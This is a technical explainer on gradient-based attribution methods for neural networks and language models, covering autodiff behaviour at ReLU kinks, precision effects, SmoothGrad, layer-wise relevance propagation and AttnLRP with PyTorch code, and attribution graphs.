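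Averaging over examples removes errors that change sign from one example to the next, but not errors that keep the same sign, which are the kind Zhang and colleagues found and corrected. An explanation of a single prediction can be averaged only over points along a path or over several baselines.

Ye (2026), in *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, compared gradients with ablation, the removal of a component from the network. Ye trained tiny transformers from scratch to reverse or sort short lists of numbers. Each had four layers, with 16 attention heads and four feed-forward blocks in total. Ye ranked these 20 components by gradient size and by how much accuracy fell when each was removed. The average rank correlation between the two rankings was 0.72 over nine training runs on reversal and 0.27 over ten on sorting, where individual runs ranged from −0.18 to 0.64.

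Redundancy explains part of the failure on sorting. Ye found that removing one of the components that gradients had overrated lowered accuracy by 3.1 percentage points on average, while removing all of them together lowered it by 43.8 points. Ye describes the joint loss as 14 times what the individual results predict, which somewhat overstates the effect because it compares the joint loss with the average for one component instead of the sum for all of them. Still, the overrated components clearly contributed to accuracy in a way that single removals did not reveal.

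Ye took these gradients with respect to weights, not inputs or activations, and did not multiply them by the change that ablation makes. The result is therefore a reason for caution about using gradient size alone, but weaker evidence about attribution patching. It also comes from models far smaller than any in practical use.

A study of larger models found a more favourable result for gradients when ranking whole layers. In *What Does Layer-Importance Reveal About Transformers and State-Space Models?*, Abbes, Islah and colleagues (2026) ranked the layers of pretrained language models with up to 70 billion parameters. They distinguish a layer's necessity (how much the loss rises when the model skips it) from its plasticity (how much its weights change in fine-tuning). In transformers, gradient-based rankings agreed better with necessity than with plasticity.

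The two studies may conflict less than they seem to. In Ye's sorting models, gradients were about three times as large in the second layer as in the last, and the heads that gradients underrated were mostly in the last layer. In the pretrained transformers, early layers were the most necessary, so a measure that favours early layers would rank the layers well. Abbes and colleagues also found that in transformers with up to 14 billion parameters, the most necessary layers tended to be the least plastic. A gradient ranking that helps decide which layers to keep could therefore be a poor guide to which ones to fine-tune.

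## Kinks, noise and rounding

Comparisons between gradients and larger changes assume that the library returned the true slope. At the input (1, 1) it can't, because zA has no single slope there. The value a2 is exactly 0, which puts the second ReLU at its corner, or kink, so the effect of a small change depends on its direction:

| Change from (1, 1) | Effect on zA per unit |
|---|---|
| raise x1 | +1 |
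| lower x1 | −2 |
| raise x2 | +4 |
| lower x2 | −5 |

The gradient of zA is (1, 5) where a2 is positive and (2, 4) where it is negative. PyTorch, JAX and TensorFlow all set ReLU's slope at zero to 0, so at (1, 1) they return (2, 4). That is correct for lowering x1 or raising x2, but not for raising x1 or lowering x2. The finite-difference check steps both ways along x1 and averages the slopes 1 and 2 to get 1.5, so it fails here even though the code has no bug.

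### Six rules, one operation at a time

PyTorch's guide to its differentiation system gives six rules for choosing a slope, in order of priority:

1. If the operation is differentiable at this point, use its derivative.
2. If it is convex nearby, use the smallest subgradient.
3. If it is concave nearby, do the same with the signs reversed.
4. If it at least has a value here, use the limit of the slopes nearby. This can be infinite, as for the square root at 0. If there are several limits, pick one arbitrarily.
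5. If it has no value here, as with the logarithm of −1, the gradient is arbitrary and usually NaN ("not a number").
6. If its result is random, mark it as non-differentiable, so that a backward pass through it raises an error.

A subgradient of a convex function at a given point is the slope of a line that touches the graph there and never rises above it. For ReLU at zero, every slope from 0 to 1, inclusive, is a subgradient.

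PyTorch applies the rules to each operation separately, so the result for a whole network can break them. For example, zB is convex near (1, 1), with gradient (2, 1) on one side of the kink and (1, 2) on the other. The smallest subgradient at the kink is halfway between them, at (1.5, 1.5), but PyTorch returns (1, 2).

The library can return the wrong derivative even where the function is differentiable. Lee, Park and Aiken (2023) give the example ReLU(t) − ReLU(−t) in *On the Correctness of Automatic Differentiation for Neural Networks with Machine-Representable Parameters*. This function equals t, so its slope is 1 everywhere. At t = 0, however, both ReLUs are at their kinks, and the library uses a slope of 0 for each, so it returns 0.

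Bolte and Pauwels (2020), in *A mathematical model for automatic differentiation in machine learning*, wrote ReLU itself in three ways and differentiated each at zero in TensorFlow:

| Program | Computed slope at 0 |
|---|---|
| ReLU(t) | 0 |
| ReLU(−t) + t | 1 |
| the average of the two | 1/2 |

All three programs compute the same function. A true gradient depends only on the function, a property Sundararajan and colleagues call implementation invariance. At a kink, the computed gradient also depends on how the code is written.

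### Ties in max and min

The maximum of several numbers has a kink wherever two of them tie for first place. The smallest subgradient there divides the gradient equally, and *Gradient of `maximum` and `minimum` functions*, a thread on PyTorch's forum, gives this as the reason why `torch.maximum` assigns 0.5 to each of two equal inputs. Other functions assign everything to one element:

| Call | How it treats a tie |
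|---|---|
| `torch.maximum(x, y)` | half to each |
| `x.max()`, `x.min()` | equal shares |
| `torch.amax`, `torch.amin` | equal shares |
| `x.max(dim=0)`, `x.min(dim=0)` | all to the element whose index it returns |
| Python's built-in `max(x)` | all to the first |
| `max_pool2d` | all to one element |

PyTorch's documentation for *torch.amax* describes the rules for the second, third and fourth rows. For the input (0.1, 0.3, 0.1), `min()` gives the gradient (0.5, 0, 0.5) and `min(dim=0)` gives (1, 0, 0). In another forum thread, *Different behaviour when min/max reduce over all vs dim*, a contributor explains that a function that returns an index should send the gradient to that index. They call the behaviour of `max_pool2d` a bug, but doubt that anyone is keen to fix it. A third thread, *Difference between SelectBackward and MaxBackward1*, describes the difference between `torch.max(x)`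 and Python's `max(x)`.

Ties are common in images. Max pooling keeps the largest value in each small window, and every value ties when the pixels in a window are identical. Boustany (2024) points out in *On the numerical reliability of nonsmooth autodiff* that such windows occur in datasets such as MNIST, where the background is uniformly black. Over such a background, the rule for handling ties can produce a regular grid of dots in a saliency map that doesn't reflect anything in the picture.

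### Why wrong slopes are rare

The usual defence is that kinks form a set of measure zero, which means that a point picked at random has zero probability of landing exactly on one. In the small network, the kinks lie on two lines in the plane, x1 = x2 and x1 + 2·x2 = 1.

Lee, Yu and colleagues (2020) showed in *On Correctness of Automatic Differentiation for Non-Differentiable Functions* that this argument is incomplete, because an earlier step in a program can send every input to the kink of a later one. For example, if the first step always outputs 1/2 and the second is ReLU(y − 1/2) + 1/2, every input puts the second step at its kink.

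Lee and colleagues consider functions that divide the input space into regions with well-behaved boundaries and apply an analytic formula (one that equals its Taylor series) in each region. A library that follows the chain rule differentiates whichever formula the program used. They proved that, for these functions, the result is the true derivative at almost every input. They know of no basic operation in practical use that falls outside this class.

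The proof also requires a suitable slope for each basic operation. The square root fails this condition at 0, where PyTorch and TensorFlow give it an infinite slope. For the square root of 0·x, the chain rule multiplies infinity by zero, so the computed slope is NaN at every x, although the function is constant and its true slope is 0. A vector length coded by hand as the square root of x1² + x2² also has a NaN gradient at (0, 0), which can break a method that evaluates the gradient at an all-zero baseline.

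### Conservative gradients

Mathematicians already had a generalised gradient for functions with kinks, the Clarke subdifferential. At a kink, it is the set of all weighted averages of the limits of nearby gradients. *How to Look Inside the Black Box* gives two reasons why it is a poor fit for automatic differentiation. A library would have to carry sets through the graph instead of single vectors, and the chain rule can produce a set that is too large. For example, |t| − |t| is always 0, so its slope is 0, but choosing slope 1 for the first |t| and −1 for the second at t = 0 gives 1 − (−1) = 2. Methods that find a correct element of the subdifferential work in forward mode, and Bolte and colleagues note that the computation they need grows with the number of inputs.

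Bolte and Pauwels (2019), in *Conservative set valued fields, automatic differentiation, stochastic gradient methods and deep learning*, instead defined a weaker object that libraries do compute. It assigns to each point x a set of vectors D(x). The set is conservative for f if, along any reasonably smooth curve x(t),

d/dt f(x(t)) = v · x′(t)   for every v in D(x(t)), at almost every t

In other words, every vector in the set must give the same rate of change along the curve. At (1, 1), the set for zA can contain (1, 5), (2, 4) and everything between them. A curve that crosses the crease is on it only for an instant, and the requirement doesn't apply at single instants. A curve that follows the crease moves in the direction (1, 1), where all of these vectors give a rate of 6.

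Bolte and Pauwels proved that a conservative set reduces to the ordinary gradient at almost every point, but the set depends on the program. Purdue University's *Automatic Differentiation Can Produce Wrong Gradients* computes the set at zero for the difference between two versions of ReLU. Although this difference is always 0, the set contains every slope from −1 to 1.

Conservative gradients also guarantee that integrating the computed gradient along a straight line gives the exact change in output, even if the whole line lies on a kink. This matters for Integrated Gradients. The line from (0, 0) to (1, 1) runs along the crease x1 = x2 the whole way, and the scores for zA depend on the convention:

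| ReLU slope at 0 | x1 | x2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.33 | 2.67 | 4 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 3.67 | 4 |

Both rows add up to the change in zA, so completeness holds, but the arbitrary slope decides how the inputs share the total.

### Finite precision

"Almost every input" refers to the real numbers. A computer can represent only finitely many of them, and a finite set has measure zero, so in principle every number it can represent could be an exception. Lee, Park and Aiken constructed a function whose computed slope is wrong at all of these numbers. Nobody would write that function by accident, but rounding does make inputs more likely to land exactly on a kink.

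In *Numerical influence of ReLU'(0) on backpropagation*, Bertoin, Gerchinovitz and colleagues (2021) trained two copies of a network on MNIST, one with ReLU's slope at zero set to 0 and the other with it set to 1. The weights stayed identical until step 65, when a value entering a ReLU was exactly zero, and then the copies diverged. The copies did not diverge in 64-bit arithmetic.

Bertoin and colleagues then drew 1,000 sets of random weights and compared the two conventions on the whole dataset:

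| Precision | Weight sets with any difference | Mini-batches with a difference |
|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 100% | 0.05% |
| 32 bits | 40% | 0.0002% |
| 64 bits | 0% | 0% |

The middle column matters more for training, which uses many thousands of mini-batches, but an attribution usually concerns a single input, so the last column is a better guide. When the conventions disagreed in 32 bits, the median difference was 25 times the size of the gradient computed with a slope of 0.

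These are gradients with respect to weights, and results about weights don't always hold for inputs. For example, Lee, Park and Aiken proved that if every unit has its own bias, the computed weight gradient is correct wherever the true one exists. ReLU(t) − ReLU(−t) meets that condition if each unit is given a bias of zero, but the computed slope with respect to the input at t = 0 is still 0 instead of 1. The theorem doesn't apply there because the output has no derivative with respect to the biases.

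Rounding can also move an input onto a kink. At (2, 1.998), a2 is 0.002 and the gradient of zA is (1, 5). BF16 numbers between 1 and 2 are about 0.008 apart, so 1.998 rounds to 2, a2 becomes 0, and the gradient becomes (2, 4). Many recent language models avoid this particular problem by using smooth activation functions. Llama 3.1, for example, uses SiLU instead of ReLU.

There seem to be no published measurements from 2025 or 2026 of how much BF16 or quantised weights change a language model's input-gradient scores. The closest evidence is indirect, as Chen and colleagues found large BF16 errors in training gradients, and Tan and colleagues ignored small logit differences because number formats alone could cause them. To measure the effect directly for one model, one can run the same prompt in BF16 and in 32 bits and compare the two token rankings.

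### Operations that pass no useful gradient

A kink affects the slope only at isolated places, while rounding makes the slope zero everywhere between the jumps, so the gradient is correct but useless for attribution. For example, if the small network rounds its inputs first, the gradient of zA at (2, 1.3) is (0, 0), even though raising x2 to 1.6 raises zA from 5 to 10.

Argmax returns the position of the largest number, which is an integer and has no gradient. A reply in *Confused about torch.max() and gradient* explains that the largest number itself does have a gradient, because taking the maximum just copies one element. Drawing a token from a list also blocks the gradient. To draw a number from a normal distribution, however, the program can compute mean + spread × noise and treat the noise as a constant, so the gradient reaches both the mean and the spread.

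A straight-through estimate keeps the rounding in the forward pass but gives it a slope of 1 in the backward pass:

```python
y = x + (torch.round(x) - x).detach()    # value: round(x), slope: 1
```

At (2, 1.3) this returns (1, 5), the gradient of the network without rounding at the rounded input (2, 1). This gradient can predict fairly well the effect of input changes of a whole rounding step or more, but it is not the sensitivity of the network with rounding, since raising x2 from 1.3 to 1.4 doesn't change its output.

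Quantised models, which store their weights in 8 bits or fewer, don't necessarily need this substitute. The rounded weights are constants, so backpropagation works normally and gives the quantised model's gradient. Rounding blocks the gradient only if the model also rounds its activations as it runs.

Mixture-of-experts models contain a discrete choice in many of their layers. A small router network scores a set of sub-networks, the experts, and sends each token to the few with the highest scores. The layer's output is typically the sum of the chosen experts' outputs, each multiplied by a weight computed from that expert's score. The gradient includes the input's effect on these weights and on the chosen experts' outputs, but treats the choice of experts as fixed.

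Suppose a router returns zA when x1 is greater than x2, and zB otherwise. At (1.01, 1) the output is 4.01 and its gradient is (1, 5), so the linear estimate of the output after raising x2 by 0.02 is 4.11. But that change makes x2 greater than x1, so the router switches to zB and the output drops to 2.05. No convention for the slope at the switching point would fix this, because the output itself jumps there.

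Jumps also break completeness. Lee, Yu and colleagues' result covers functions with jumps, so the gradient is still correct almost everywhere, but Bolte and Pauwels' result about straight lines requires a continuous function. With the router and a baseline of (0, 1), Integrated Gradients gives x1 a score of 2 at (2, 1), but the output rises by 4, from 1 to 5. The missing 2 is the jump at x1 = 1. More steps cannot recover it, so an error that stays large as steps are added may indicate a switch between experts.

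### Shattered gradients

Even a correct gradient can be uninformative if it changes too quickly from one input to the next. For inputs between 0 and 1, the function 2·ReLU(x) − 4·ReLU(x − 1/2) rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0. Applying it twice gives two peaks, and applying it ten times gives 512 peaks and 1,024 straight pieces. Each piece is about 0.001 wide, with a slope of either 1,024 or −1,024. The output stays between 0 and 1, but changing the input by only 0.001 can reverse the sign of the slope.

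Balduzzi and colleagues found a similar effect in ordinary deep ReLU networks with random weights (*The Shattered Gradients Problem*, 2017). The backward pass keeps a unit's derivative only if the unit is active. If a unit active for one input has an even chance of being active for another, the two inputs' gradients lose about half of what they share at each layer. The correlation between the gradients therefore shrinks exponentially with depth, until the gradient looks like white noise as the input varies.

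Skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output, greatly slow this decay because they give the gradient a route around the ReLUs. Transformers have them too, so their gradients should shatter less than those of plain deep networks. Training changes the weights, so a result about random networks gives only a rough idea of the noise in a trained one.

### SmoothGrad

Smilkov and colleagues (2017) proposed *SmoothGrad*, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input:

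SmoothGrad(x) = (1/n) · Σ_k ∇f(x + ε_k)

Each ε_k is a fresh set of random numbers from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. For images, they suggested setting σ to 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values, and saw little improvement beyond about 50 copies. The copies can run as a batch:

```python
def smoothgrad(f, x, sigma, n=50):
    noisy = (x + sigma * torch.randn(n, *x.shape)).requires_grad_()
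    (g,) = torch.autograd.grad(f(noisy).sum(), noisy)
    return g.mean(0)

zA = lambda v: model(v)[:, 0]
smoothgrad(zA, torch.tensor([2., 1.]), 0.5, n=100_000)   # about [1.07, 4.91]
```

Fifty copies take 50 forward and 50 backward passes. For the 10,000-token prompt in the earlier budget, that is equivalent to about 110 forward passes, or just under two minutes. The random error shrinks with the square root of the number of copies, so halving it takes four times as many.

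At (1, 1), a little noise makes a2 positive half the time, and the average approaches (1.5, 4.5) whatever slope the library uses at the kink. At (2, 1), the answer depends on σ:

| σ | SmoothGrad for zA at (2, 1) |
|---|---|
| 0 (plain gradient) | (1, 5) |
| 0.5 | (1.07, 4.91) |
| 2 | (0.86, 3.63) |

Each σ gives the gradient of a different, smoother function, because averaging the gradients over the noisy copies is the same as taking the gradient of their average output. No row is therefore a better estimate than the others. With the 1,024-piece function and noise much wider than a piece, the slopes nearly cancel and SmoothGrad is close to zero. That is reasonable for someone interested in the overall trend, but it hides how sensitive the network is at the original input, so a cleaner-looking map is not necessarily more accurate.

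Taking absolute values before averaging, rather than after, prevents the slopes of 1,024 and −1,024 from cancelling, so the score is 1,024 instead of about zero. For text, the noise is added to the embeddings, and most noisy embeddings don't correspond to any token. Integrated Gradients has the same problem.

### Changing the map but not the prediction

Random noise changes a gradient map haphazardly, but someone can also search for the input change that alters it most. Sarpong and Commey call it well documented that such changes can produce arbitrary attribution maps with a negligible effect on the prediction. A small input change d alters the gradient by about H·d, where H is the Hessian. If d is at right angles to the gradient, the first-order term of the Taylor estimate is zero, so the output changes only by the second-order term, ½ · dᵀ·H·d. That term shrinks with the square of the step,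 while H·d shrinks only in proportion to it. Where the curvature is high, a tiny step can therefore change the gradient a lot and the output very little.

The function f = x1 + 50·x2² has gradient (1, 0) at the point (1, 0). Raising x2 by 0.02 only raises the output from 1 to 1.02, but it changes the gradient to (1, 2), so x2 goes from a score of zero to the highest score.

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2019), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, found changes of this kind for image classifiers. The altered images looked the same to a person and kept their predicted labels, but their saliency maps were very different. Dombrowski and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations Can Be Manipulated and Geometry Is to Blame*, made the map resemble a picture of their choice while keeping the network's output nearly constant.

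In a ReLU network, where the Hessian is zero, a step across many creases can have the same effect as high curvature. The search itself needs non-zero second derivatives, so both teams replaced ReLU with a smooth approximation called softplus while searching:

softplus(t) = (1/β) · log(1 + exp(β·t))

The second derivative of softplus is never more than β/4, and a larger β makes softplus more like ReLU. Dombrowski and colleagues also used softplus as a defence, because computing the map with a small β limits how quickly the gradient can change, and so how much a small change to the input can alter the map. They showed that this is closely related to SmoothGrad. For a single ReLU, averaging the gradient over noisy inputs turns the jump in slope from 0 to 1 into a gradual S-shaped rise, and softplus does nearly the same with one backward pass instead of 50. But the map is computed from the softened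 network, so it may differ from the original network's map even when nobody has tampered with the input.

Both maps can be exact gradients at their own inputs, so the attacks don't show that the library computed anything incorrectly. They are most worrying when someone who controls the input has a reason to mislead whoever reads the map, as an applicant might when submitting a document to an automated screening system. The most damaging changes are unlikely to occur by chance. It is still worth computing the map for a few slightly altered inputs that get the same prediction, since features that rank highly in only one map are poor evidence about what the model relies on.

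## Attribution with altered backward rules

The softplus defence softens the network before differentiating it. Other methods leave the forward pass and the model's output unchanged, but make some operations pass back something other than their derivative. For example, the straight-through estimate gives rounding a slope of 1 where the true slope is 0. The methods in this section change the backward rules of ReLUs, attention and normalisation layers, mostly because plain gradients look noisy in deep networks and can rank a transformer's tokens little better than chance.

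### Custom backward functions and stop-gradients

Guided backpropagation, which Springenberg and colleagues introduced in 2014, changes only the rule for ReLU. It requires the incoming derivative g to be positive as well as the ReLU's input a:

a receives g if a > 0 and g > 0, and 0 otherwise

In PyTorch, a user can write this as an operation with its own backward function. The weights below are from the first PyTorch example.

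```python
class GuidedReLU(torch.autograd.Function):
    @staticmethod
    def forward(ctx, a):
        ctx.save_for_backward(a)
        return a.clamp(min=0)

    @staticmethod
    def backward(ctx, g):
        (a,) = ctx.saved_tensors
        return g.clamp(min=0) * (a > 0)

x = torch.tensor([2., 1.], requires_grad=True)
z = W2 @ GuidedReLU.apply(W1 @ x + b1)   # still [5., 4.]
(g,) = torch.autograd.grad(z[0], x)      # [2., 4.]
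```

The derivatives of zA with respect to h are (2, −1). The rule keeps the 2 and replaces the −1 with 0, so only the path through a1 reaches the input. The results for three output numbers at (2, 1) are:

| Output number | Gradient | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|
| zA | (1, 5) | (2, 4) |
| zB | (2, 1) | (2, 1) |
| zA − zB | (−1, 4) | (1, 2) |

The last row gives x1 a positive score, although raising x1 reduces class A's lead. That row also differs from the first row minus the second, which is (0, 3). Because the rule depends on the sign of g, the backward pass no longer computes a weighted sum of the Jacobian's rows.

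The other way to alter a rule is a stop-gradient, which makes the backward pass treat a value as a constant. PyTorch calls it `detach()`, JAX `jax.lax.stop_gradient` and TensorFlow `tf.stop_gradient`. One line gives an operation the value of one expression and the slope of another:

```python
y = new + (old - new).detach()           # value of old, slope of new
```

A stop-gradient can't implement guided backpropagation, which depends on the sign of the incoming gradient g, because the forward code runs before g is computed. For rules it can implement, a stop-gradient needs no custom backward function, and the backward pass remains an ordinary vector-Jacobian product. With either a stop-gradient or a custom backward function, a finite-difference check against the original network should fail.

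### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which Bach and colleagues published in 2015, passes back shares of the output instead of derivatives. It starts with the value of the chosen logit, called its relevance, and divides that among the values in the layer before, in proportion to what each contributed. For a layer y_j = Σ_i W_ji·x_i + b_j, the basic rule is

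R_i = Σ_j (W_ji·x_i / y_j) · R_j

ReLU passes relevance back unchanged. In practice a small number ε goes into the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.

For the small network, zA = 5 is the sum of 6 from h1 and −1 from h2, so h1 has relevance 6 and h2 has relevance −1. The value a1 = 3 is the sum of 2 from x1, 2 from x2 and −1 from the constant, and a2 = 1 is the sum of 2 from x1 and −1 from x2.

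| | x1 | x2 | Constant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| through a1 | 4 | 4 | −2 | 6 |
| through a2 | −2 | 1 | | −1 |
| sum | 2 | 5 | −2 | 5 |

The scores (2, 5) are the same as gradient times input. To see why, suppose that the relevance of each of a layer's outputs is its value times its ordinary derivative, R_j = y_j·g_j. The rule then gives

R_i = Σ_j (W_ji·x_i / y_j) · y_j·g_j = x_i · Σ_j W_ji·g_j

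The last sum is the ordinary derivative with respect to x_i, so R_i is also a value times its derivative. ReLU preserves this property because an active unit leaves both the value and the derivative unchanged, and an inactive unit has a relevance of zero. The property holds at the start, where the relevance is zA times 1, so it holds at every layer back to the input.

In a ReLU network without biases, the scores also add up to the logit. Removing the constant −1 from a1 raises zA to 7 at (2, 1) but leaves the gradient unchanged at (1, 5), so the scores are still 2 and 5, which now add up to zA. Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* that computing LRP as gradient times input also has the advantage of needing no ε, because it involves no division.

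The basic rule therefore adds nothing new for ReLU networks, and its maps are as noisy as those of gradient times input. Image researchers have often preferred the z⁺ rule, which shares out relevance among the positive contributions only:

R_i = Σ_j ( max(W_ji·x_i, 0) / Σ_k max(W_jk·x_k, 0) ) · R_j

For zA, all 5 units of relevance go to h1 and then split equally, giving (2.5, 2.5). For zB, the rule gives (2.5, 1.5).

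### Products, normalisation and softmax

LRP's basic rule assumes a layer with fixed weights. Transformers contain three operations that don't fit.

Attention layers multiply attention weights by values, and the feed-forward layers of models such as Llama multiply one vector by another that gates it. Both are products of two activations, which gradient times input counts twice. If the factors are 2 and 3, the product is 6, but each factor gets a score of 6, for a total of 12.

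Normalisation layers cause the opposite problem. RMSNorm divides a vector by its root mean square, so scaling the vector up or down leaves the output unchanged. The output therefore has zero slope in the direction of the vector, and the gradient-times-input scores add up to zero. For the vector (3, 4), RMSNorm turns the 3 into 0.85, and the inputs 3 and 4 get scores of 0.54 and −0.54 for that output. Llama models apply RMSNorm just before computing the logits, so the scores for the input to that RMSNorm add up to about zero whatever the logit is.

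When all N inputs to a softmax are zero, each output is still 1/N. Part of the output therefore cannot be attributed to any input, much like a bias. Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024) report in *AttnLRP* that earlier rules that assigned all the relevance to the inputs were often numerically unstable.

*XAI for Transformers* (2022) identified attention and normalisation as the main reasons gradient explanations of transformers are unreliable. It proposed treating the attention weights and the normalisation denominator as constants, an approach later papers call CP-LRP. In the RMSNorm example, with the denominator held constant, the 3 scores 0.85 and the 4 scores zero.

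### AttnLRP as one backward pass

AttnLRP, the method Tan and colleagues used for their study of model failures, keeps the constant denominator but lets relevance reach the queries and keys as well as the values. Its rules are:

| Operation | Rule |
|---|---|
| Matrix multiplication by fixed weights | basic LRP rule |
| Activation function such as SiLU | pass relevance back unchanged |
| Product of two activations | half to each factor |
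| Normalisation | treat the denominator as a constant |
| Softmax s of inputs x | R_i = x_i·(R′_i − s_i·Σ_j R′_j) |

R′ is the relevance arriving at the softmax outputs. Achtibat and colleagues derived the softmax rule from a first-order Taylor expansion. Arras and colleagues proved that this rule is gradient times input for that step, and showed that stop-gradients can produce all the other rules. The whole method is then one ordinary backward pass through a slightly edited model, followed by multiplying the gradient by the embedding.

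For a Llama-style model, the edits are short:

```python
import torch.nn.functional as F

def scaled(t, c):                        # value of t, derivative times c
    return t.detach() + c * (t - t.detach())

def rms_norm(x, weight, eps=1e-6):
    rms = (x.pow(2).mean(-1, keepdim=True) + eps).sqrt()
    return weight * x / rms.detach()

def gated(gate, up):                     # SiLU(gate) * up
    return scaled(gate * torch.sigmoid(gate).detach() * up, 1/2)

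def attention(q, k, v):
    return F.scaled_dot_product_attention(
        scaled(q, 1/4), scaled(k, 1/4), scaled(v, 1/2), is_causal=True)
```

With `emb` as the input embeddings and `logit` as the output number, the scores are:

```python
(g,) = torch.autograd.grad(logit, emb)
scores = (g * emb).sum(-1)               # one per token
```

SiLU(t) is t times the sigmoid of t, so detaching the sigmoid makes SiLU pass its relevance back unchanged. Queries and keys get a factor of one quarter because their relevance goes back through two products, each of which halves it: first attention weights times values, then queries times keys. These factors are constants outside the softmax, so the code can still use a fused attention kernel. Setting the factors for queries, keys and values to 0, 0 and 1 gives CP-LRP's treatment of attention.

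Other software replaces the backward function of every layer, which is slower. On Llama-3.2 1B, Arras and colleagues found the stop-gradient version 1.5 to 1.6 times as fast as the explicit implementation in LXT, the AttnLRP team's library. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) instead walks through the graph that the differentiation library has already recorded and applies an LRP rule at each node. According to LXT's documentation, LRP is patented and free of charge only for personal and scientific use, so the licence is worth checking before using any of these in a product.

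AttnLRP does not solve saturation in attention. Its softmax rule still uses the local slope, so the queries and keys of a saturated head get almost no relevance. *Revisiting LRP* argues that existing LRP methods also do not account for the positional encoding, which represents word order, and that this breaks conservation and loses relevance associated with position.

### How well the transformer rules work

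Achtibat and colleagues replaced tokens from most to least relevant, then from least to most, and measured the area between the two curves of the model's confidence. For next-word prediction on Wikipedia with LLaMA 2 7B, the area was 10.93 for AttnLRP, 7.85 for CP-LRP, 4.05 for Integrated Gradients, 0.18 for gradient times input and −0.07 for random relevance scores.

AttnLRP's advantage over CP-LRP varied with the architecture. One question-answering test measured how often the token with the highest attribution lay inside the correct answer in the text. With Flan-T5-XL, it did so 94% of the time for AttnLRP and 91% for CP-LRP. With Mixtral 8x7B, which has expert routing and gated feed-forward layers, the figures were 96% and 50%. This fits the explanation that products and softmaxes need their own rules, since Mixtral has more of them.

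Arras and colleagues used grammar as a reference. They took about 29,000 Wikipedia sentences in which at least one noun of the opposite number stands between the subject and the verb, and explained the logit difference between the singular and plural verb. The table gives the share of cases where the subject was among the two highest-scoring tokens:

| Method | BERT-base | GPT-2 small | Llama-3.2 1B |
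|---|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 77.5% | 70.5% | 88.4% |
| CP-LRP | 68.8% | 73.8% | 69.0% |
| Length of the gradient | 77.5% | 59.2% | 28.3% |
| Gradient times input | 29.2% | 26.2% | 36.5% |
| Random scores | 8.0% | 27.7% | 24.1% |

The altered rules make a large difference on Llama, where plain gradients do little better than chance. On BERT, the length of the gradient does as well as AttnLRP, and on GPT-2, CP-LRP does slightly better. Arras and colleagues could not explain why the model families differ. The test assumes that when a model picks the right verb, it does so because of the subject, which is plausible but not certain for every sentence.

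*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compared attribution scores with the effect of removing one token at a time. On two sentiment datasets with BERT, CP-LRP correlated better with these effects than AttnLRP, although it does worse on tests that remove many tokens in sequence. Holding attention constant helped most in the middle and later layers, while AttnLRP's product rule could be better in the early ones.

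Jantsch and colleagues make the division of relevance between the query, key and value paths adjustable. Their method, Layer-wise Target Propagation, sends the output weights of the chosen token back through the frozen network and gives the three paths weights that add up to 1. AttnLRP's split of a quarter, a quarter and a half is one such choice. To test the scores on Llama 3.1 8B, they measured how much probability the correct answer kept when they zeroed the top-scoring tokens, and subtracted this from how much it kept when they zeroed all the others. On factual prompts their method scored 28.1, Integrated Gradients 14.6, gradient times input 8.7 and random scores 8.6. They did not include AttnLRP in this test, so it is unclear how much the adjustable weights add.

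### Attribution graphs

Stop-gradients can also make the whole remaining computation linear. Freezing both of the small network's ReLUs in their active state makes zA equal to x1 + 5·x2 − 2 at every input. In a linear function, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients from zero and setting one input to 0 all give the same scores. Setting x1 to 0 in the frozen network therefore lowers zA by exactly 2, which is x1's gradient times input, but the same change lowers zA by 3 in the real network.

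Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, built attribution graphs for language models on this idea. They first trained a transcoder, a wide network that reproduces the outputs of the model's feed-forward layers using only a few active units at a time. Many of these units, which they call features, respond to something a person can recognise, such as a particular word or the start of an acronym. For a single prompt, they then

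- replaced the feed-forward layers with the transcoder, plus error terms that make up the difference from the original outputs,
- froze the attention weights and the normalisation denominators at their values for that prompt.

Between one feature and the next, everything is now linear. The edge from feature s to feature t is

activation of s × derivative of t's input with respect to that activation

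Ameisen and colleagues compute the derivative with a backward pass that stops gradients at the feed-forward outputs, the attention weights and the normalization denominators. The edges into a feature sum to its input, and the graph exactly reproduces the model's logits on the prompt it was built for.

One graph shows how a small 18-layer model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". Separate paths lead from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" through features for writing each word's first letter. "National" has almost no influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it works mainly by changing where the model attends, an effect the graph does not cover.

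The main drawback of freezing attention is that a graph shows what information moved from one token to another but not why the model moved it. For example, when a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends with "Aunt", the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku traces the prediction "Sally" to the earlier "Sally". It doesn't show that the model attended there because the word before it was "Aunt". When the same model answers a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, the graph traces the answer "B" to the letter B in the list of options but leaves out how the model recognised 1945 as correct. Ameisen and colleagues say they found many cases where this makes the graphs "essentially useless". Attention scores could be attributed to pairs of features, one from the query and one from the key, but the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of features.

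The frozen network also responds to changes differently from the original. When Ameisen and colleagues switched off a feature in the real model, the effects on later features had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influence the graph assigned to it. Perturbing both networks produced changes with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 one layer later, and the discrepancies grew with each further layer. They therefore treat a graph as a source of hypotheses to test by intervention. The open-source tool circuit-tracer computes the graph and lets users set features to chosen values to see how the output changes, according to its page, *Attribution graphs and circuit tracing for language model interpretability*.

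### Maps that resemble the input

Guided backpropagation produces much sharper pictures than the plain gradient, often with clean outlines of objects. Nie and colleagues argued in 2018 that this is partly because the method reconstructs the image. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (Zheng, Sang and Xu, 2025) proved a similar result under milder assumptions and for more rules. In a network with one hidden layer, random weights and enough units, the attribution map is approximately a scaled copy of the input.

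A hidden unit without a bias is active only if its weight vector makes an angle of less than 90° with the input. Guided backpropagation adds positive multiples of the active units' weight vectors, so their components along the input accumulate, while their perpendicular components tend to cancel. The plain gradient adds some of these vectors and subtracts others, so the components along the input tend to cancel too.

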